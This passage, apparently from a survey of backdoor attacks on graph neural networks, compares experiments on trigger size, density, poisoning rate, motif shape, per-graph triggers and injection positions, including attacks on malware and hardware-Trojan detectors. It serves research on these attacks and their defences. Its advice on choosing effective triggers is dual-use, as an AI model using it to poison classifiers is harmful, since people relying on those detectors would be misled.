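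The agreement is only rough, since the calculation predicts a slight recovery between 0.4 and 0.5 that Zhang and colleagues do not mention. Lower classifier accuracy could also explain the downward trend. Deleting edges at random destroys information that the classifier needs, and with two classes, every fake account misclassified as genuine counts as a successful attack. The sparsest hosts have lost the most edges, so a less accurate model could produce the same trend without a stronger backdoor. Zhang and colleagues plot only the attack success rate for this test, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations. But lower accuracy would not explain a dip at exactly 0.3.

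The degree explanation fits the density sweep less well. Zhang and colleagues report that attack success on the original Twitter graphs only rises with trigger density, but if the size of the change in degree were all that mattered, success should dip near a density of 0.52. Possibly the network learns more easily from unusually high degrees than from unusually low ones, or the densities they tested were too far apart to show a dip. Testing trigger densities in small steps around the host's density, with a clean model as a control, would distinguish between these explanations.

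### Poisoning rate

A higher poisoning rate gives the network more examples of the trigger with the target label. Every study that varies the rate finds that attack success rises with it, but the rise can be modest. *Motif-Backdoor* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) tested five poisoning rates with triggers of three or four nodes. On DBLP_v1, a collection of 19,456 small graphs made from computer science publications, attack success with GIN was 64.01%, 67.22%, 72.78% (at the default rate of 10%), 73.10% and 75.88% as the rate increased.

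The success rate rises by about 12 points over the whole range. The individual steps are less certain, because the result at 10% has a standard deviation of 3.64 points over five runs. The step from 72.78% to 73.10% could easily be noise.

DBLP_v1 also shows that a large number of poisoned graphs does not guarantee success. Poisoning 10% of it means poisoning about 1,460 graphs, yet the attack succeeds less often than Zhang and colleagues' default attack on Twitter, which poisons 49. Zheng and colleagues attribute the weak result to the dataset's size, because clean graphs far outnumber poisoned ones. But they poison 10% of every dataset, so that ratio is always the same. On the molecules of NCI1, the same attack on the same architecture succeeds 99.72% of the time with about 310 poisoned graphs. The difference must come from something else, such as the structure of the clean graphs.

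*Fine-tuning is Not Fine* varies the poisoning rate from 1% to 9% in steps of two percentage points, for three attacks on AIDS, Fingerprint and PROTEINS. Without a defence, attack success rises and clean accuracy falls as the rate increases. On AIDS, which has 1,600 training graphs, these rates correspond to between 16 and 144 poisoned graphs. At the lower end, the network has very few examples of the trigger to learn from, so success might be expected to rise steeply there.

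Two reruns of the random-subgraph attack suggest that a bigger trigger can more than make up for a lower poisoning rate. Both used PROTEINS, a GIN and the same target class. Zheng and colleagues limited the trigger to four nodes (six node pairs), poisoned 10% of the training graphs, and reached a success rate of 60.53%. Zhang, Sun and colleagues used a trigger of about eight nodes (28 node pairs), poisoned half as many graphs, and reached 96.34%. The two groups wrote their own training code and split the data differently, so this 36-point gap is weaker evidence than a sweep within one experiment.

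### Success near 100% and the role of node features

*BadImplant* contains the most detailed recent sweeps. Trigger size and density seem to make almost no difference in them, which appears at first to contradict the earlier sweeps. The main experiments train a GCN on a version of CIFAR-10 in which each image is converted to a graph with about 118 nodes. The attacker uses three triggers, each with its own target label.

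The success rate of every trigger stays between 99% and 100% when trigger size increases from 2% to 30%, when density increases from 20% to 100%, and when the stated poisoning ratio increases from 1% to 30%. Success cannot rise much from 99%, so these results do not show that the settings are irrelevant. Averaged over the three triggers, the failure rate falls, as expected, from 0.73% at a size of 2% to 0.04% at 30%, but the differences are too small to matter to an attacker.

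A 2% trigger has only two or three nodes in a graph of about 118 and is joined to the host by a single edge, yet three such triggers lead the model to three different labels. They probably work because of the random features of their nodes, which *BadImplant* draws once for each trigger. CIFAR-10 graphs have five features per node, so even a three-node trigger adds the same 15 random numbers to every graph it poisons.

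One result in the density sweep shows that the model can tell triggers apart by their features alone. At a density of 100%, an Erdős–Rényi trigger is a complete subgraph, so the three triggers, which all have the same number of nodes, have the same structure. They differ only in their features, yet each leads to its own target label 99.92% of the time.

The smallest triggers lead to nearly the same conclusion. Two nodes can form only two structures, joined or not joined, which is too few for three labels. With three nodes at a density of 0.8, three independently drawn triggers all have different shapes only about 13% of the time. Otherwise, at least two share a shape, and the model again has to rely on features to tell them apart.

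Structure may still help the model distinguish triggered graphs from clean ones, but these sweeps cannot show how much because the trigger nodes' features are always present. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore nearly uninformative about how size and density affect a subgraph trigger, even though they come from the largest dataset and the finest steps. A useful control would be to repeat the sweep with trigger node features copied from ordinary nodes. The near-perfect success of the three-node triggers in *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* calls for the same caution, since three nodes can form only a few different structures.

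Other evidence suggests that structure alone can be a weak signal when nodes have their own features. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) tests a version of Xi and colleagues' attack that alters only the topology, and reports no significant success on graph classification. The paper concludes that the topology of a subgraph trigger is inadequate. That is too strong as a general claim, because purely structural triggers reach 98% on Mutagenicity in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

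Zhang and colleagues' experiments are a cleaner test of structure, because their only node feature is degree, which is determined by the edges. However, a trigger that leaves its nodes' degrees unchanged might do much worse.

### Size and density together

All the sweeps so far change one setting at a time, so they cannot show interactions between settings. *BadImplant* also varies trigger size and density together on Reddit-Multi-12k, combining sizes of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% with densities from 1% to 100%. The graphs in this dataset represent discussion threads, and their only node feature is degree.

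Attack success depends heavily on trigger size and density. Triggers of 20% size have success rates above 95% at densities of 2% to 10%, while triggers of 5% size do best at 10% to 20%. Average success is highest at a size of 10% and a density of 20%. Larger triggers seem to need lower densities. *BadImplant* describes density as "inversely proportional" to size for a successful attack, which is too exact, because a density of 10% works well for all three sizes.

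The discussion of this grid states that with a density of about 10% to 20%, the model learns all three triggers with a "high ASR between 25% and 60%", where ASR is the attack success rate. That range is probably a mistake, because 25% would not be high. The main results for the same dataset, at a size of 10% and a density of 20%, give success rates of 99.64%, 98.76% and 98.72%, which agree with the grid's best cell.

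The pattern is easier to understand in nodes and edges than in percentages. An average thread has 391 nodes and an average degree of 2.3.

| Trigger size | Nodes | Densities that work well | Edges in trigger | Average degree within trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 20 | 10–20% | 19–38 | 1.9–3.8 |
| 10% | 39 | 10–20% | 74–148 | 3.8–7.6 |
| 20% | 78 | 2–10% | 60–300 | 1.5–7.7 |

The successful triggers have between 19 and 300 edges, but their average degree stays between about 1.5 and 8. Average degree is $(t-1)\rho$, so a larger trigger needs a lower density to stay in that range. The inverse relationship may therefore reflect a range of average degrees that works well, rather than a direct trade-off between size and density.

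Very sparse triggers fail because they have too few edges; a 20-node trigger with a density of 1% has about two. Dense triggers also fail, which is more surprising, because a dense cluster should stand out in a thread where most nodes have one or two edges. They probably fail because the experiment uses three triggers. At a density of 100%, the triggers have identical structure, as on CIFAR-10, but here they also have identical features, because every node in them has the same degree. A model cannot assign three labels to the same trigger. If it always chooses one label, the trigger for that label succeeds every time and the other two never do, so the average success rate is about a third.

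The problem begins well before density reaches 100%. A 39-node trigger has 148 edges on average at 20% density and 593 at 80%. The standard deviation is 11 edges in both cases, which is about 7% of the first average but only 2% of the second. Three triggers drawn from the same random model therefore become more alike as density rises, and the network has less information for telling them apart.

If this is correct, the grid measures how well a network can tell three triggers apart rather than how well it can learn one. An attacker with a single target label might succeed with a dense trigger on the same data. Zhang and colleagues found that success rises with density, but they used one trigger, so the grid does not contradict them. It does show that their default density of 0.8 is a poor choice for several triggers at once. *BadImplant* uses 20% for the Reddit datasets, a value chosen by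 cross-validation, so its main results there come from settings tuned for success.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Across the studies, poisoning more graphs eventually lowers clean accuracy. *BadImplant* reports the clearest numbers for this on CIFAR-10, where the clean model has an accuracy of 52.56%.

| Stated poisoning ratio | Average success of three triggers | Clean accuracy drop (points) |
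| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99.76% | 0.52 |
| 2% | 99.85% | 0.17 |
| 5% | 99.93% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 99.94% | 1.39 |
| 15% | 99.95% | 2.66 |
| 20% | 99.98% | 4.53 |
| 30% | 100% | 11.33 |

Raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 30% adds a quarter of a point to attack success and lowers accuracy by nearly 11 points, so the attacker gains almost nothing beyond the first row or two of the table. Because the rate applies separately to each trigger and each non-target class, a 30% rate poisons about 81% of the training graphs. Seven of the ten classes are not targets and lose 90% of their correctly labelled graphs, so a drop of only 11 points is perhaps surprisingly small.

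At low poisoning rates, many correctly labelled graphs remain, particularly in large datasets. When Zheng and colleagues reran the random-subgraph attack at 10% poisoning, accuracy fell by between 0.5 and 1.8 points on DBLP_v1, which has over 14,000 training graphs, and by more than four points on PROTEINS, which has about 800. The smaller drop on the larger dataset fits this pattern, but the datasets differ in other ways too, so size may not be the only reason.

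Results differ on whether larger triggers reduce accuracy more. Xu and colleagues found that the accuracy loss grows slightly as the trigger grows from 5% to 20%. With a 20% trigger at random positions, GIN loses 2.80 points on Mutagenicity and 3.93 on facebook_ct1, while GraphSAGE loses 1.03 and 2.27. Xu and colleagues suggest that a larger trigger modifies more of the graph and blurs the boundary between the classes. *BadImplant* shows no such trend. The loss is 0.39 points at the smallest trigger size and 0.41 at the largest, and never more than 0.96 in between. In *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks*, the loss varies by less than 0.7 points as the trigger grows from one node to three.

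The method of insertion could explain the disagreement. Xu and colleagues replace edges inside the host graph, so a larger trigger destroys more of the original structure and the network learns from damaged graphs. *BadImplant* attaches new nodes and leaves the host graph intact. But the two experiments also use different datasets, architectures and node features, and neither compares insertion methods while varying trigger size.

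Conversely, a larger trigger might do less harm to accuracy on clean graphs. If a trigger is too small for the network to detect, the poisoned graphs are simply graphs with wrong labels, and they interfere with what the network learns about clean ones. Once the trigger is large enough to detect, the network can learn the false labels as a special case and leave its other predictions largely unchanged. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* offers some support for this. In its results, the more a triggered graph resembles the original, the lower the success rate and the greater the loss of accuracy. However, the paper's explanation is hard to reconcile with that result, because it links greater similarity to a more evident trigger and a more effective attack.

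Most of these losses are small compared with the uncertainty in measuring them. Twitter has 494 test graphs, so an accuracy of about 0.7 has a sampling error of about two points. For Bitcoin, which has 220 test graphs, the error is about three points. Testing the clean and backdoored models on the same graphs reduces the error in the difference in their accuracy, but results still vary between training runs. A trend of one or two points across a size sweep therefore needs many repeated runs to be credible, while the 11-point fall in *BadImplant* is large enough to be credible without them.

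Overall accuracy can also obscure which classes the errors fall in. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* breaks accuracy down by class and shows that backdoors reduce it particularly for the attacker's target class. If that class makes up a tenth of the test set, a ten-point loss within it lowers overall accuracy by only one point.

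## Experiments that compare trigger shapes

Two triggers with the same number of nodes and edges can have different shapes. For example, four edges among four nodes form either a ring or a triangle with a tail. If a network learns the exact pattern of edges, another shape of the same size and density should not activate the backdoor. If it learns something coarser, such as a group of nodes with unusually high degrees, many shapes should work equally well. The experiments mostly suggest that networks learn something coarser, although few hold size and density exactly constant.

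### Three random generators

Zhang and colleagues compared Erdős–Rényi, small-world and preferential-attachment triggers on Bitcoin, Twitter and COLLAB, with the density set to 0.4. Erdős–Rényi triggers had the highest attack success rate. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the other two generators produce subgraphs that look more like parts of clean graphs.

Differences in density could explain only some of these results. The generators miss the requested density of 0.4 by different amounts, and success rises with density in Zhang and colleagues' other experiments. Low density could therefore explain why the small-world triggers do worse than the Erdős–Rényi triggers on Bitcoin and Twitter. But the Erdős–Rényi triggers also do better than triggers that are denser on average, namely the preferential-attachment triggers on all three datasets and the small-world triggers on COLLAB,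 though the density differences on COLLAB are slight.

A sparse trigger may work in the opposite way, by removing edges. Clean graphs in Twitter and COLLAB have densities just above 0.5, so a trigger of density 0.4 removes more edges than it adds. The table gives the expected net change for each generator.

| Dataset | Erdős–Rényi | Small-world | Preferential attachment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
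| Twitter | −9.6 | −14.8 | −4.8 |
| COLLAB | −11.6 | −8.6 | −9.6 |

On COLLAB, the Erdős–Rényi trigger removes the most edges, which is consistent with it performing best there. On Twitter, the small-world trigger removes more edges but still performs worse, so neither version of the density explanation accounts for the whole ranking. However, these edge counts are averages, and the count for a single Erdős–Rényi draw on COLLAB has a standard deviation of five edges, which is larger than the gaps between the generators. Zhang and colleagues mention no repeated draws, so chance in a single draw may have influenced the result. A cleaner comparison would use many triggers from each generator, all with the same number of edges.

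The comparison on Bitcoin provides almost no evidence about generators, because the two triggers are identical in more than a third of cases. Preferential attachment always produces a path of two edges. An Erdős–Rényi draw with three nodes at density 0.4 produces that path 37% of the time, a single edge 55% of the time, and a triangle 8% of the time.

All three triggers are probably rare in Twitter graphs as exact shapes, which complicates the explanation from rarity. A 63-node Twitter graph has about $10^{13}$ sets of 13 nodes, but if its edges lay at random, the expected number of sets forming one particular shape with 31 edges would be only about 0.1. The figures are similar for shapes with 26 or 36 edges, which the other two generators produce. Real Twitter graphs are less random, but probably not enough to make any of the three shapes common. Any harmful resemblance to clean graphs must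 therefore be looser, for instance in how evenly the edges are spread over the nodes.

On that measure, Erdős–Rényi triggers usually lie between the other two. Small-world triggers have more evenly spread edges, because rewiring moves only one end of each edge, so every node keeps a minimum number. Preferential attachment creates hubs, which makes the spread less even. It is not obvious why the trigger in the middle should work best, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how closely the triggers resembled the clean graphs.

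### Fixed and redrawn triggers

Changing the trigger's shape from graph to graph tests more directly whether the network learns a shape. On Twitter, Zhang and colleagues drew a new Erdős–Rényi trigger for every poisoned training graph and every test graph, always with 13 nodes and a density setting of 0.8. The attack succeeded on 81% of the non-target test graphs, compared with 82% for a single fixed trigger. Clean accuracy was 0.66 with redrawn triggers and 0.67 with the fixed one. The one-point difference in attack success amounts to two or three of the 245 fake accounts in the test set, which is too few to distinguish the two versions of the attack.

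Zhang and colleagues suggest that redrawn triggers work because they are structurally similar and may even be isomorphic (identical apart from node numbering). At this size and density, however, two draws almost never have the same shape. The poisoned training graphs therefore contained mostly different shapes, and nearly all the test graphs contained shapes that did not appear in training. The network must have learned a statistic that the draws shared, such as the number of edges or the raised node degrees.

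This result makes the comparison of generators harder to interpret. If the network responds the same way to different Erdős–Rényi draws, then the advantage of Erdős–Rényi triggers over the other two kinds must come from a property that differs between families of shapes, or from chance. Training on Erdős–Rényi triggers and testing with small-world or preferential-attachment triggers that have the same number of edges would help, because the attack success rate would show directly how much of the family's structure the network had learned.

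The test of redrawn triggers also covers only one dataset, and at a high density, where random triggers are unusually similar. Redrawn triggers might do worse at a density of 0.4. On Bitcoin, redrawing would mean switching between a triangle, a path and a single edge, which are quite different shapes.

### Counting small motifs

Zheng and colleagues compared all eight connected shapes with three or four nodes, which they label M31 to M46. They used the program Orca to count how often each shape occurs in the target class and in the other class. They then attacked GCN, SAGPool and GIN models on four datasets with each shape separately, inserting it at random positions.

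The table describes the motifs. The last column gives the average number of copies in a DBLP_v1 graph of the target class.

| Motif | Shape | Edges | Density | Present in NCI1 | Copies per target-class graph, DBLP_v1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M31 | Path of three nodes | 2 | 0.67 | Yes | 49.84 |
| M32 | Triangle | 3 | 1 | No | 19.68 |
| M41, M42 | Path and star of four nodes | 3 | 0.5 | Yes | 33.03 and 185.08 |
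| M43 | Ring of four nodes | 4 | 0.67 | No | 0 |
| M44 | Triangle with a tail | 4 | 0.67 | No | 16.74 |
| M45 | Ring of four nodes with one diagonal | 5 | 0.83 | No | 0 |
| M46 | Complete subgraph of four nodes | 6 | 1 | No | 19.36 |

The counts include only exact matches, in which the chosen nodes have the motif's edges and no others. If matches with extra edges also counted, M45 could not have a count of zero on DBLP_v1, because every complete subgraph of four nodes would contain several copies of it.

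On NCI1, all five absent motifs made better triggers than the three present ones. They are absent because rings of three or four atoms are strained, and most rings in molecules have five or six. Zheng and colleagues saw similar patterns on the other datasets and concluded that a motif that is missing or infrequent in the data often works better than one that is present.

The two groups of motifs differ in edge count as well as rarity, with three to six edges in the absent motifs and two or three in the present ones. NCI1 graphs have a density of only about 0.075, so nearly every edge in the trigger is new to the host. The result could therefore be another case of triggers with more edges doing better, regardless of their rarity.

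The most informative comparison is between the triangle (M32) and the four-node path and star (M41 and M42). All three have three edges, and the triangle works better despite having one node fewer, which is evidence that the arrangement of edges matters. But the triangle's edges are also concentrated on fewer nodes, so each node gains about two edges, compared with an average of 1.5 for the path and the star. If the network responds to raised degrees, the triangle would work better regardless of how rare it is.

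Zheng and colleagues' other main finding is that, among motifs common in the data, those that occur more often in the target class make better triggers than those that occur more often in the other class. In DBLP_v1, for example, the motif M41 has 33.03 copies per graph in the target class and 9.34 in the other. As a trigger against GCN, it succeeded on 67.46% of graphs, more than any other motif.

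This looks at first like the opposite of the finding about rare motifs, but the two have a common explanation. What might matter is how well the presence of the motif predicts the target label in the poisoned training set. Let $p$ be the poisoning rate and $\pi$ the target class's share of the clean graphs. Let $a$ be the share of clean target-class graphs that contain the motif, and $b$ the share of other clean graphs that do. Among all the training graphs that contain the motif, the share with the target label is

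$$\frac{p + (1-p)\,\pi a}{p + (1-p)\,[\pi a + (1-\pi)\,b]}$$

If the motif is absent from clean graphs, $a$ and $b$ are both zero and the share is 1, so the motif predicts the target label perfectly. If the motif is common only in the target class, $b$ is small and the share is again close to 1. The worst trigger is a motif that is common in the other class, because many clean graphs then teach the network to associate it with the wrong label. (This formula is simple arithmetic and does not come from Zheng and colleagues.)

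Another possible explanation for the result on DBLP_v1 is that M41 is typical of the target class. A clean model may then treat M41 as evidence for that class, so inserting it would push graphs towards the target label even without poisoned training data. Inserting each motif into graphs and classifying them with a clean model would separate this effect from the backdoor.

### Rules for choosing a motif

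Zheng and colleagues derived three rules for their attack from these observations. The attacker should first prefer motifs that are absent from the data, then motifs that occur more often in the target class than elsewhere, and then motifs with more edges. Five candidate motifs are absent from NCI1. Their counts are all zero, so the second rule cannot separate them, and under the third rule the attacker should choose the complete subgraph, M46.

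An attacker can apply the rules with little data. Zheng and colleagues repeated the counts on 5% of each dataset and got similar results. For the target class of DBLP_v1, the counts differ from those for the full data by at most 13%. They reported a maximum of 11.61% because they divided by the counts from the sample. The sample also preserves the differences between classes, though less closely. On NCI1, the two classes differ by 17.64 copies of M31 per graph in the full data and by 11.32 in the sample.

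A small sample is less reliable for showing that a motif is absent. Five percent of PROTEINS is about 56 graphs, and a sample of that size would miss a motif that occurs in 1% of all graphs more than half the time. This should matter little to the attacker, since by the same reasoning a motif that rare is nearly as good a trigger as an absent one.

The order of the rules is more doubtful. M43 and M45 never occur in the target class of DBLP_v1. If they are also absent from the other class, the rules would pick one of them ahead of M41, the motif that worked best with GCN in the earlier test. The main results suggest that the rules did not select M41. The attack on GCN and DBLP_v1 succeeded on 31.62% of graphs when the rules chose the motif, less than half the 67.46% achieved with M41. Both experiments inserted the motif at random positions. Either the rules selected a much worse motif than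 M41, or the experiments differed in a way that Zheng and colleagues do not describe.

*GRAFT* (Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao, 2026) adapts the rules to attack GNNs that check circuit designs for hardware Trojans (malicious changes to a circuit) and piracy. Like the earlier attack, GRAFT starts with absent motifs. Unlike that attack, it gives priority to the ones with fewer edges, because they are easier to build into a circuit without changing what the circuit does.

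Both report high success rates, but GRAFT does not compare motifs with each other, so its rate of up to 100% is not evidence for either preference. Its test sets for hardware Trojans contain only five to eight circuits each. Its triggers also take up at least 10% of a circuit's nodes, or about 67 nodes in the smallest circuit, so they must contain far more than one motif of three to five nodes.

### Chosen motifs against random triggers

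Zheng and colleagues also tested whether choosing a motif as the trigger by the rules works better than drawing one at random. Their full attack also chooses the trigger's position, but a simpler version inserts the chosen motif at random nodes. Comparing that version with an Erdős–Rényi trigger therefore isolates the effect of the choice of trigger. Both attacks use triggers of at most four nodes and poison 10% of the training graphs.

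| Dataset | GCN: random / motif | SAGPool: random / motif | GIN: random / motif |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PROTEINS | 51.53% / 71.92% | 65.38% / 67.78% | 60.53% / 70.30% |
| AIDS | 49.38% / 92.69% | 38.24% / 65.42% | 94.50% / 98.75% |
| NCI1 | 76.15% / 96.12% | 55.13% / 88.01% | 76.13% / 97.71% |
| DBLP_v1 | 14.29% / 31.62% | 54.22% / 70.11% | 39.76% / 70.74% |

The chosen motif does better in all twelve cases, by about 20 percentage points on average. This is the strongest evidence that the choice of a small trigger matters, but weaker evidence that rarity is the reason.

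The random trigger has a density setting of 0.8. If it has four nodes, it has at least four edges in 90% of draws, which makes it one of the motifs M43 to M46. None of these occurs in NCI1, so the random trigger was very probably absent from that dataset, like the chosen motif. It still did 20 points worse than the chosen motif with GCN and 33 points worse with SAGPool.

Rarity alone cannot explain such a gap. Edge count might explain part of it, because M46 has six edges and the random triggers average 4.8. Some of the random triggers may also have had only three nodes, since Zheng and colleagues give four as a maximum. If so, many of those would have been three-node paths, which are common in NCI1. Settling the matter would require the success rate and shape of each random trigger.

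### Activating a backdoor with a different motif

Zheng and colleagues also trained GCN models with one motif as the trigger and tested them with another, using every pairing of the eight motifs on all four datasets. On AIDS, a model trained with the triangle, M32, gave the target label to 84.13% of test graphs that contained a triangle and 84.63% of those that contained a ring of four nodes, M43. The ring was not a trigger in training, yet the difference amounts to fewer than two graphs out of about 320.

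Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the way the network aggregates information. If all nodes have the same features, a network that averages neighbours' vectors computes the same vector for a node in a ring of three as for one in a ring of four. For the same reason, it computes the same node vectors for a ring of six nodes as for two triangles. In a host graph, the match is only approximate, because the trigger's nodes also have neighbours outside the ring. But in a sparse molecule, either ring has nearly the same local effect, adding about two edges to each of a few nodes.

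This is consistent with the result for redrawn triggers on Twitter. In both experiments, the backdoor worked with a shape that was not used in training, provided that the new shape changed the host's nodes in a similar way. The interchangeable triggers on Twitter had 13 nodes and came from the same random model, whereas here two specific, different shapes can replace each other.

Zheng and colleagues sort the motifs into three series by structure and success rate: M31, M41 and M42, which have no closed loop; M32 and M43, which are simple rings; and M44, M45 and M46. They regard motifs in the same series as substitutes for each other. The series differ roughly as one would expect if node degree mattered most. Nodes in the first series average 1.3 to 1.5 edges within the trigger, nodes in the rings have exactly two, and nodes in the last series average between two and three. However, M44 has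 the same average as the rings but is in a different series, so average degree cannot fully explain the grouping. One of M44's nodes has three edges and another only one, and a network can respond to that unevenness.

Sometimes a different motif works better than the one used in training. On PROTEINS, the attack on a model trained with M44 succeeded on 63.33% of graphs when tested with M44 and 71.75% when tested with the complete subgraph, M46. The gap is about 11 of the roughly 133 non-target test graphs, so it is only suggestive. Zheng and colleagues mention similar cases, including models trained with M42 on NCI1.

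They speculate that M46 can activate these backdoors because it contains all the other motifs. This is true if one ignores the extra edges, but a GNN uses those edges when it aggregates neighbours. A simpler possibility is that M46 produces a stronger version of the same signal. Its nodes have three edges each within the trigger, compared with an average of two in M44, so a network that has learned to respond to raised degrees should respond more strongly. M46 may also disrupt the host graph more and cause more errors in a clean model.

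Containment and signal strength don't explain every case. On DBLP_v1, M41 and M42 outperform M46 with half as many edges. Clean graphs in that dataset contain many copies of M46, so a motif's frequency may matter more there than its signal strength.

### How far rarity explains success

The Bitcoin results are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a trigger must be rare. Zhang and colleagues' three-node triggers cannot be rare shapes there, because an average clean graph contains about ten triangles and around forty paths in which two unconnected transactions are both linked to the central one. Yet the attack succeeds on 78% of the illicit transactions.

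If every clean graph contains such a shape, then $a = b = 1$ in the formula for how well a motif predicts the target label. With 5% poisoning and two classes of equal size, the share of graphs with the target label is $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.525$, so a network that relied on the presence of the shape would do little better than chance. The clean model's 40% error rate on these transactions accounts for only part of the attack's success.

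The Bitcoin data also doesn't support the idea that Erdős–Rényi triggers beat preferential-attachment triggers because they are rarer. The preferential-attachment trigger is always a path, and the Erdős–Rényi trigger is rarer only if it is a triangle, which has a probability of 8%.

The trigger might still be rare in some respect other than its shape. The attacker places it on randomly chosen nodes, most of which are not the centre of the ego network, and adds edges where clean graphs seldom have them. The resulting combination of degrees may be unusual even though the shape is common. This version of the hypothesis also fits the redrawn triggers on Twitter and the rings on AIDS, because several shapes could produce the same unusual statistic. It is harder to test, because the tester must first find out which statistic the classifier uses. Counting motifs, as Zheng and colleagues do, would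 only be a rough guide to that statistic.

### Fixed triggers and triggers made for each graph

GTA, the attack of Xi and colleagues, generates a separate trigger for each host graph instead of just choosing a good shape for a dataset. They compared it with two attacks that use one trigger for all graphs. The simpler one fixes the trigger as a complete subgraph and optimises a single feature vector that all its nodes share. The other optimises the trigger's edges and a separate feature vector for each node. In the table, the attacker has access to 1% of the data for the user's task. WinMal contains graphs of function calls in Windows programs, and the other tasks involve molecules.

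| Task (data used to pre-train the model) | Fixed complete subgraph | Fixed, edges and features optimised | Separate trigger for each graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WinMal (WinMal) | 87.2% | 94.4% | 100% |
| AIDS (Toxicant) | 89.4% | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| Toxicant (AIDS) | 80.2% | 85.5% | 99.8% |
| AIDS (ChEMBL) | 92.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| Toxicant (ChEMBL) | 83.5% | 86.0% | 96.4% |

The benefit of generating a trigger for each graph varies by dataset. It raises the success rate by 10 to 14 points over the optimised fixed trigger on Toxicant, but by only 1.5 to 2.5 points on AIDS. With 5% of the data and a model pre-trained on ChEMBL, both attacks reach 100% on AIDS, so the advantage disappears. Xi and colleagues also found that adding nodes to a small trigger helps less when the trigger is generated for its host graph than when it is fixed.

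These figures do not isolate the effect of shape, because all three attacks optimise node features, and the two better ones have more freedom to do so. They do show that adding more edges is not always best. When the attacker used a model pre-trained on Toxicant to attack AIDS, the complete subgraph changed the average degree of the graphs by 0.016, about twice as much as the per-graph triggers, but succeeded less often.

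Xi and colleagues tested GTA on a model that uses call graphs to classify Android apps from the AndroZoo collection as benign or malicious. GTA had a success rate of 97.2% when it could change only a graph's edges, compared with 100% when it could also change node features. This is further evidence against the claim in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* that structure alone is inadequate, although that work tested different data. Xi and colleagues did not test the fixed triggers under this restriction, so it remains unclear how much better it is to tailor the structure to each graph than to use a fixed one.

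Zheng and colleagues reran GTA with triggers of at most four nodes as an ordinary poisoning attack, in which the attacker does not supply the model. They compared it with their motifs and the Erdős–Rényi triggers. Averaged over four datasets and three architectures, the attack succeeded on 76.4% of graphs with GTA, 76.8% with the fixed motif at random positions, and 56.3% with the Erdős–Rényi trigger. A well-chosen fixed trigger did as well as one generated for each graph, even though GTA also looks for a suitable place in the host graph.

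The results behind these averages vary by dataset. On PROTEINS with GIN, GTA beat the fixed motif by 84.96% to 70.30%, while on AIDS with SAGPool it lost by 47.65% to 65.42%. Zheng and colleagues trained GTA's generator with a GCN as a stand-in for the target model, which may partly explain its poor result on SAGPool. But GTA also lost narrowly on AIDS with GIN and won on NCI1 with SAGPool, so the choice of stand-in does not explain the whole pattern.

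Other comparisons are less favourable to GTA. Downer and colleagues cite a study by Guan and colleagues in which GTA performed about as well as the random method, whereas Zheng and colleagues found a gap of 20 points. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Bkd-FedGNN*, tested triggers in federated learning, where several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Fixed triggers had higher success rates than GTA in most of their graph classification tests. In their main results, the best combination was a small-world trigger placed according to a clustering score, which reached 82.24%, while GTA at random positions reached 13.87%. The two attacks also place their triggers differently, so the gap does not measure the effect of shape alone.

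## Experiments that compare injection positions

In most experiments so far, the attacker picked the host nodes at random. An attacker could instead follow a rule, such as rewiring the nodes with the most edges. The choice affects how many of the graph's original edges the trigger overwrites, how many other nodes lie within a few steps of the trigger, and how much evidence for the graph's true class survives. Researchers have tested around ten rules and disagree about which nodes are best.

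### Degree and density

Zhang and colleagues compared random selection with three rules, in which the attacker chooses the $t$ nodes with the highest degrees, the lowest degrees, or the most edges among them. They kept the other settings at their defaults. The table gives attack success, with the backdoored model's clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Random | Highest degree | Lowest degree | Densest set |
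| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bitcoin | 78% (70%) | 78% (71%) | 83% (71%) | 82% (69%) |
| Twitter | 82% (69%) | 68% (70%) | 55% (69%) | 28% (70%) |
| COLLAB | 76% (75%) | 76% (73%) | 74% (72%) | 76% (75%) |

Injection position matters a great deal on Twitter and hardly at all on the other two datasets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that random selection gives the most stable results. On Twitter, random selection and the densest set differ by about 130 of the 245 fake accounts in the test set, which is far too many to be sampling error. On Bitcoin, the differences are five or six graphs out of 110.

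The densest set probably fails on Twitter because the trigger changes so little there. At random nodes, the 13-node trigger adds about 22 edges overall. If the chosen nodes already have a density of 0.8, the same as the trigger's, the expected net change is zero. If they form a complete subgraph, the trigger only deletes edges, two or three per node. The 28% success rate is no higher than without a trigger. When Zhang and colleagues gave fake accounts without a trigger to a model backdoored at random positions, it also labeled 28% of them as genuine.

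The same reasoning fits the highest-degree rule, because well-connected accounts tend to have many edges among themselves. But it fails for the lowest-degree rule. If only a tenth of the pairs among those nodes have an edge, the trigger adds a net 55 edges, more than twice as many as at random positions, and each trigger node gains about eight. By the degree explanation that fitted the host-density experiment, this position should work best, but the attack succeeds on only 55% of graphs.

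One possible reason is that the trigger brings these nodes' number of links closer to the average. An account with ten links that gains eight more is still well below the average of 32. Random selection mixes hubs with peripheral accounts and links nodes from separate parts of the graph, which may create combinations of degrees that clean graphs rarely contain. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

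The 82% success rate on Bitcoin suggests that the trigger was a path or a single edge, and that at the densest position it worked by deleting edges. Most Bitcoin graphs contain triangles, so the densest set of three nodes is usually a triangle. If the trigger were also a triangle, inserting it there would change nothing, and the attack would succeed no more often than without a trigger. Nearly all triangles in an ego network include the central transaction. Deleting one of that transaction's edges leaves a node with no edge to the centre, which never happens in a clean Bitcoin graph.

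Deleted edges might also explain why the densest set works on COLLAB but not on Twitter. Every joint paper links all its authors to each other, so co-author networks consist largely of complete subgraphs, and one with a fifth of its edges missing may be conspicuous. Follower networks are not built this way. A simpler explanation is that a clean model already assigns about half of the triggered COLLAB graphs to the target label, so position can affect only the other half.

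### How GNNExplainer scores parts of a graph

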